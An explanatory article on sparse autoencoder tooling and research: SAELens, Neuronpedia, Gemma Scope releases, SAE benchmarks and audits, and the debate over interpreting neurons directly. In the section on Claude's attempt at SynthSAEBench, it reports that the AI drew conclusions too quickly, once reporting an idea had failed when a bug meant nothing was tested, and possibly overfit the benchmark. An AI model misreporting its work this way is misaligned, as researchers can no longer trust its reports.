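Splicing in an SAE changes the model even when the researcher leaves every latent alone, because the reconstruction is imperfect. With Bloom's layer 8 SAE, GPT-2 small's loss rose from about 3.3 to 3.45. If removing one latent then raised the loss to 3.46, a researcher comparing that with the original model would see an increase of about 0.16, but about 0.15 of it would come from the reconstruction.

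SAELens has a setting, `use_error_term`, that adds back the missing part, e = x − x̂. With no intervention, the output is then exactly the original activation. If the researcher sets latent *i* to zero, the result is:

```
x_new = (x̂ − fᵢ W_dec,ᵢ) + e = x − fᵢ W_dec,ᵢ
```

The activation now differs from the original only by the latent's contribution. The error has to be computed from the unedited reconstruction, since an error computed after the edit would cancel it out. Comparing the edited and unedited reconstructions also isolates the latent, but the later layers then receive an inaccurate activation in both runs and may not respond normally.

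The error term is a good control, but it is also a part of the model that the SAE has not explained. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* studied how Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "the dogs that the man feeds are", and described the mechanism as a circuit of latents and error terms from the Gemma Scope SAEs. Removing the error terms in the residual stream made the circuit's performance collapse. A circuit that works only with its error terms included may be correct, but some of its computation happens in vectors that nobody has interpreted.

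### Working outside TransformerLens

An SAE from the library is an ordinary PyTorch module, so it can process activations from any source. With a model from Hugging Face's Transformers library, the researcher registers a hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen layer runs, and passes the layer's output to `sae.encode`. Some configuration files give both the Hugging Face and TransformerLens names for the hook point. Transformers can also return all the hidden states as a list, but the first item is the token embedding, so the output of layer 31 is item 32.

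nnsight, a library from the National Deep Inference Fabric, offers a more convenient way to do the same thing. The researcher writes the interventions inside a block of code, and nnsight applies them as the model runs. The guide's example sets the ten strongest latents on each token to zero and writes the decoder's output back into the model, but it leaves out the error term. Anyone who copies it to measure what those latents do should add the error back.

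Researchers can use `SAETransformerBridge` for models that the older TransformerLens class doesn't support, such as Gemma 3. It has the same commands as `HookedSAETransformer` but depends on TransformerLens 3, which the guide describes as a beta. For GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the developers recommend the older class because its support is more mature.

### Neuronpedia's part

A researcher can easily read the strongest examples for one latent in a notebook, but doing this for 16,384 latents means processing a lot of text and storing the results. Neuronpedia does this once for everybody. The SAE in the example above has its own page there, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, where researchers can look up latent 1000 by the same number it has in code.

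Each latent's dashboard also shows how often it fires, and visitors can test the latent on their own text. Neuronpedia users can search for latents by the meaning of their labels or by running a sentence through the model. They can also steer a model by strengthening or weakening latents, then chat with the modified model. Programs can use the same functions through an API, which opened in March 2024. Decode publishes the code and data under the permissive MIT license.

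A language model writes most labels by reading the examples that activate a latent most strongly and briefly describing what they have in common. These descriptions are guesses, so a researcher who relies on one should read the examples it was based on.

In the May 2026 newsletter *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a batch of SAEs. Adam Karvonen trained SAEs for four Qwen 3 models, Bartosz Cywiński trained one for Olmo 3 32B, and three more came from Alibaba. Chanin added support for them to SAELens, and Neuronpedia produced the dashboards and labels and included the data in its bulk exports. Lin and Chanin ask people who need many latents to download those exports, because the site limits the rate of individual requests.

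Neuronpedia now depends less on other people's software to run its models. Lin's *Introducing: interp-engine* (August 2026) presented an engine, built from scratch, that handles the site's production work, including activations and steering. Its 34 standard hook points have the same names across model families, which would remove some of the naming trouble described above.

### The open releases

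Gemma Scope gave outside researchers far more SAEs to load. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the collection of hundreds of SAEs on July 31, 2024, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. The collection covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and selected layers of the 27B model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) write in *Gemma Scope* that they released it because the cost of training a full set limited what researchers outside industry could do.

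Gemma Scope 2 does the same for the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 3, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for the chat versions by further training the SAEs for the pretrained versions on the models' own answers to users' questions. The release also includes transcoders and models that span several layers, for tracing how one latent influences another. Google recommends a width of 64k or 256k for most purposes, with an L0 between 30 and 60.

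In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues reported that Neuronpedia had dashboards for more than 64 million Gemma Scope 2 latents. These are only part of the release, which has SAEs at three places in every layer, each in two widths and at two levels of sparsity. For a single 27B model with 62 layers, those SAEs alone have about 104 million latents.

Other companies have released SAEs too. Neuronpedia hosts one from Goodfire, an interpretability company, for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. In an earlier preview, *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, Goodfire explained why it kept the L1 penalty even though newer architectures scored better on some measures. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs seemed to have some latents that fired on a great deal of text, and Goodfire did not want to delay its release to investigate. McDougall and colleagues chose JumpReLU but added a penalty against such latents. Alibaba's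 *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses TopK with 50 or 100 latents per token and covers Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, including models that send each token through only some of their parameters.

Individuals can share SAEs in the same way. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, by the Hugging Face user dams2005, provides seven SAEs for a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, packaged for SAELens. dams2005 checked that the exported weights matched the originals exactly and that the library could load and run them, but these checks show only that the export worked. The SAEs were trained on about 20 million activations, a fifteenth of what Bloom used for GPT-2 small, and their normalized reconstruction error is between 0.27 and 0.34. If that error is normalized by variance, they explain about 66 to 73% of the variance. Bloom's explain more than 92%, but for a much smaller model. The latents in the dams2005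 release have no labels.

Uploads don't need approval before `from_pretrained` can load them, so users have to judge their quality themselves. Some uploads are mainly useful for comparison. For example, seonglae shared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B in *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*. Judging by their names, they seem to cover three training datasets with two random seeds each, which would let a researcher see how much the latents depend on the dataset or the seed.

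### Use in research

Some researchers take the training code and change it. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, wrote that SAELens "formed the backbone of our codebase". An ordinary SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computes them. Farnik and colleagues therefore trained two SAEs together, one on the input *x* of a feed-forward layer and one on its output *y*, and added a penalty on the connections between them:

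```
L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ / k²) Σ |J|
```

MSE is the mean squared error. *J* is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output latent changes when each input latent changes slightly. With 32,000 latents on each side, the table has about a billion entries per token. But TopK SAEs with *k* = 32 have only 32 latents active on each side, so the program needs only 1,024 of those entries. Training a pair on a small Pythia model took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one standard SAE.

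The penalty made the connections much sparser with only a slight loss in reconstruction. The connections were also much sparser in trained language models than in copies with random weights, which suggests that the method picks up something the models learned. The method works on one feed-forward layer at a time, and the released version handles only the older GPT-2 style of layer.

Other researchers need only the finished SAEs. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) examines how SAEs are affected by pruning, which means deleting some of a model's weights to make it smaller. The researchers loaded GPT-2 SAEs from SAELens and compared them with new ones trained on the pruned model, so they had to train only the second set. The SAEs they loaded were trained on OpenWebText, as were those Bloom made during MATS.

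The PyPI package *saev*, which trains SAEs on vision models, began as a fork of a fork of the repository for Bloom's MATS code.

Nobody has a good count of the library's users. Decode Research's GitHub page showed about 1,000 stars and 196 forks in late 2025. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest more than use.

### Other libraries

Marks's dictionary_learning is the closest alternative for people who want to change how SAEs work. SourcePulse's *dictionary_learning by saprmarks* lists five architectures, each with its own trainer, and describes the project as research code. SAELens has more features outside the training loop, especially its registry and its tools for intervening in a model.

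Sparsify, a leaner library from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, trains TopK SAEs and transcoders on Hugging Face models. It computes activations during training, so it doesn't need disk space to store them. One command can train SAEs for many layers across several GPUs. A SAELens run reads from one hook point, so covering every layer of a large model means running the model again for each layer or storing a huge number of activations. Sparsify also needs little setup. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used the library's default settings to train SAEs for two Qwen3 models and chose little beyond the layers. However, default settings may not suit a model they haven't been tuned for.

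OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, has a library for training SAEs, interpreting them and displaying the results, which together cover much of what SAELens and Neuronpedia do. The group used it to make Llama Scope, a set of 256 SAEs covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which Neuronpedia also hosts. The library is still under development, and PyPI's *lm_saes* (2026) has a beta of version 2 from April. The OpenMOSS library or Sparsify may be a better fit for a team training a complete set of SAEs on a large model. A researcher who wants to load a published SAE and start experimenting will usually write less code with SAELens.

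## How well do these sparse autoencoders recover what a model represents?

Researchers judge SAEs by proxies because nobody has a list of the model's own features to check an SAE's latents against. These proxies include how much the reconstruction raises the model's loss and how easily someone can describe what a latent responds to. Close reconstruction does not show that the latents match the model's features.

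Even the loss is hard to interpret. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that splicing one of the best SAEs into a model's residual stream usually makes the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Neel Nanda, one of Bloom's mentors at MATS, replied that researchers didn't know how to evaluate SAE quality, but guessed that SAEs could still be useful. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled spending the first half of 2024 trying to improve "pretty mediocre metrics" and learning little from it.

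### SAEBench and its audit

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a broader set of tests with eight metrics. Bloom, Chanin, Tigges and Lin were among the co-authors. The team also released more than 200 SAEs from seven architectures to compare on these metrics. One metric, sparse probing, checks whether a classifier can detect a concept from only a few latents. Others measure how interpretable the latents are, how well they separate concepts, and whether researchers can use them to make a model forget a topic.

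SAEs that scored better on older proxy metrics, such as reconstruction, did not reliably do better on practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly worse than other architectures on those metrics but were much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with SAE size.

Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), checked the new metrics' reliability in three ways: by repeating each test on the same SAE with a different random seed, by comparing scores with the truth on synthetic data, and by testing whether scores distinguished SAEs from different stages of training. Two metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings. The first removes the latents linked to one concept and measures whether only that concept is affected. The second deletes the latents behind a misleading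 cue, such as gender in a classifier meant to identify professions. Chanin concluded that nobody should use either to evaluate SAEs.

Both of those metrics measure how well an SAE separates concepts, so the audit weakens part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. The remaining metrics were also noisier than researchers had assumed. The most reliable was a version of sparse probing called sae-probes, but even it distinguished poorly between variants of the same architecture. Chanin estimates that properly testing one change to an SAE on this suite costs more than $1,000 in computing, because each comparison needs several seeds and several levels of sparsity.

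### Absorption, hedging and the wrong L0

Some failures, such as feature absorption, lower the training loss, so the loss doesn't reveal them. Suppose a model has one feature for dogs and another for golden retrievers, with directions at right angles. Both features are active on the word "retriever", so an SAE with a separate latent for each needs two latents to reconstruct that activation. It needs only one if the retriever latent points along the sum of the two directions and the dog latent stays inactive. The reconstruction is just as good with fewer active latents (a lower L0), so training favors this arrangement. Anyone who then uses the dog latent to find mentions of dogs will miss the golden retrievers.

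Feature hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for two orthogonal features, "dog" and "leash". Each fires with strength 1, and "leash" appears on half of the dog tokens and nowhere else. Ignoring the decoder offset, the average squared error on dog tokens is 0.5 if the latent points along "dog", but 0.19 if it tilts about 32 degrees toward "leash". Training therefore produces a latent that combines "dog" with some of "leash", which doesn't match any single feature in the model.

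A badly chosen L0 can also produce mixed latents, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued in an earlier paper, *Sparse but Wrong*. If too few latents are allowed to fire on each token, each one combines parts of several features that tend to occur together. If too many are allowed to fire, the surplus latents fit small errors in the reconstruction, which also pulls them away from the directions of individual features. The choice of L0 therefore affects what the latents mean, as well as the trade-off between a short description and an accurate one, and nobody knows the right value for a real model.

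### A benchmark with known features

SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built into SAELens in 2026, tests sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features are known. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is a random unit vector, adjusted slightly to reduce its overlap with the others. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbor. The researchers estimate that a billion features would be about this crowded in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

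The program generates each activation as follows:

```
g ~ N(0, Σ)                             draw correlated random numbers
zᵢ = 1 if gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), else 0      decide which features fire
cᵢ = zᵢ · ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢ εᵢ)              choose how strongly
c_child = 0 unless c_parent > 0         apply the hierarchy
a = Σᵢ cᵢ dᵢ + b                        add up the directions
```

The matrix Σ makes some features tend to fire together. Φ⁻¹ converts a feature's firing probability pᵢ into a threshold, which is lower for more common features. The threshold is about 0.25 for the most common feature, which has a probability of 0.4, and about 3.29 for the rarest, which have a probability of 0.0005. In the third line, εᵢ is random noise, and the average strength μᵢ runs from 5 for the most common features to 4 for the rarest.

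The hierarchy covers 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees. Each feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can fire only when its parent does, and only one of the four can fire at a time, just as an animal may be a dog or a bird but not both. The program raises the children's initial probabilities to make up for the times these rules keep them from firing. An average of 34 features are active in each activation.

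The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. Training on 200 million activations takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100.

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

```
explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the activations)
```

F1 measures how well each latent's firings match a true feature's activations. The program pairs each latent with the true feature whose direction is closest. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active, and recall is the share of the feature's activations on which the latent fires. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a latent fires 100 times, 60 of them when its feature is active, and the feature is active 120 times in total, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.5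 and F1 is about 0.55. The benchmark averages F1 over all latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAEs of each architecture at each level of sparsity. The Chanin and Garriga-Alonso documentation gives these averages at an L0 of 25, where direction match is the average cosine between latents and true features after pairing them one to one:

| Architecture | Explained variance | F1 | Direction match |
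|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.835 | 0.446 | 0.693 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.753 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.779 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
| Standard L1 | 0.765 | 0.556 | 0.604 |

Matching Pursuit reconstructs best but has the worst F1. Matryoshka has the best F1, though only standard L1 reconstructs worse. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As expected, the other architectures then reconstructed less well, but Matching Pursuit reconstructed better while its latents matched the true features less. Its encoder picks whichever direction most reduces the remaining error, and when features overlap more, that direction can reduce the error through an accidental overlap instead of matching a feature.

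Matryoshka training discourages absorption. If the dog latent is in the first level and the retriever latent is in a later one, the loss rises when the dog latent fails to fire, because the first-level reconstruction then lacks its dog component. The extra constraints on the early latents make the full reconstruction somewhat less accurate. Matryoshka SAEs also have a smaller advantage at low L0, apparently because many latents die.

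With fewer latents firing, at an L0 of 20, the F1 scores of BatchTopK and JumpReLU rose to 0.818 and 0.824, although about 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active on average. Matryoshka's score fell to 0.860. The documentation attributes the improvement in the first two to absorption. If a dog latent doesn't fire on retrievers, the SAE has fewer correct firings to make, so an L0 of 25 probably forces some incorrect ones.

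No SAE matched logistic regression, a simple classifier trained with the correct answers, which reached an average F1 of 0.974. A linear method can therefore recover the information from the activations. Every feature here is a direction by design, so the common explanation for poor SAE results, that language models don't store concepts as directions, doesn't apply. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the training methods need to improve.

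That conclusion is sound for the synthetic data, but it doesn't rule out a second problem in real models, where some concepts may not be single directions. The researchers also had to guess how many features to include and how strongly to correlate them. When they changed these settings, Matryoshka still generally ranked first on latent quality and Matching Pursuit first on reconstruction. One exception was that standard L1 had the best direction match when they made firing strengths vary much more.

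### Claude's attempt at the benchmark

The benchmark suits automated research because training runs take twenty minutes and produce a clear score. Soon after releasing it, Chanin told Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, to improve the SAEs and left it running in a loop. In each round, Claude picked an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and produced a report. It raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching logistic regression. Direction match rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The maximum at this width may be about 0.87, the score Chanin got by training a decoder directly on the true features' activity.

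Chanin occasionally added or removed ideas, and some of the improvements came from options already in Chanin's code. One was to start training with more latents per token and gradually reduce the number. Claude found another improvement by itself in a 2010 paper on dictionary learning, the older field from which SAEs descend. The method, LISTA, encodes the activation, subtracts the reconstruction, and uses the remainder to correct the latents' values. A couple of corrections helped, but using more than three, or adding adjustable parts to the encoder, improved reconstruction while making the latents track the true features less well. Matching Pursuit had failed in much the same way.

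Chanin suspects that Claude tuned the SAE too closely to one synthetic model, and plans to use a varied set of synthetic models next. Early tests on language models gave mixed results, and the LISTA encoder seemed to break at the setting that had worked on the benchmark. Claude also drew conclusions too quickly. In one round, a bug kept the experiment from testing anything, but Claude reported that the idea had failed. Another researcher, using several Claude agents on the same task, reached 0.989 with a different method that drops any latent not needed for the reconstruction. That score is higher than logistic regression's, but it also comes from optimizing against a single benchmark.

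### Random baselines

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found lower recovery on synthetic data with known features. Three of the four architectures it tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The SynthSAEBench results, which include an F1 of 0.88, seem to contradict this, since the explained variance there was not much higher, at 77 to 84%.

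Much of the gap could come from what each test measures. The 7 to 9% is a share of all the true features, while F1 is an average over latents. Each latent is scored against the feature it most resembles, so features that no latent resembles don't affect the score. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, even a perfect SAE in SynthSAEBench could have a separate latent for only a quarter of the features. A high F1 therefore means that the latents are good detectors, but it doesn't measure what share of the features they cover.

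*Sanity Checks* also tested SAEs on real activations, which SynthSAEBench cannot do. It compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose latents had random directions or random activation patterns. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behavior. A readable dashboard or a good probing score is therefore weak evidence that training found the model's own features. The fully trained SAEs may still be better in ways these tests are not sensitive enough to detect, which would fit with Chanin's audit.

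### The return to neurons

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed unreadable, but by late 2026 several groups were disputing this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate half-neuron. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of half-neurons had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how far one looks into weak activations and what counts as one job.

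The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), has a SAELens maintainer as its first author. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many specialized parts, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, though the comparison passages were random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. In a harder test, activity simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting a neuron.

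These results mainly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons really do have several unrelated meanings, and they tested one model.

In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and used them to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026) then looked at what neurons add to the residual stream in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by how strongly it fires. One neuron they describe promotes "John" for two inputs with little in common, the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

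In a follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful. They found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons have the practical advantage of needing no training.

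The sparsity claim looks weaker in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, but the number rises, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. The largest model needs an average of about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, compared with the 30 to 60 active latents that Google recommends for its Gemma 3 SAEs. The comparison is rough, since the SAEs also lose information and many of them read a different part of the model, but it suggests that a full account of one prediction in terms of neurons would be very long. Arora and colleagues' circuits can be much smaller because they cover only what matters for a particular behavior. inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire left one always-active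 expert untouched, and that including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used, and whether the descriptions would still work on jailbreaks, nonsense or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about such unusual cases.

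The best argument for keeping SAEs may be that neurons don't cover the whole model. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs and many of the Gemma Scope ones read the residual stream, which has no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the feed-forward neurons, because the stream needs compression more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, both sides could be right about different parts of the network. However, Linsefors doesn't offer this as a defense of SAEs and doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice.

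Anthropic's research notes for June 2026 describe SAEs as a valuable tool and include a new variant from the Fellows Program, the turn-averaged SAE. A month earlier, Anthropic wrote that it had learned a great deal from tools such as SAEs, but that they "don't speak for themselves". It was introducing a method that turns activations into ordinary language.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to fully break models down into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include finding the causes of unwanted behavior and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less.
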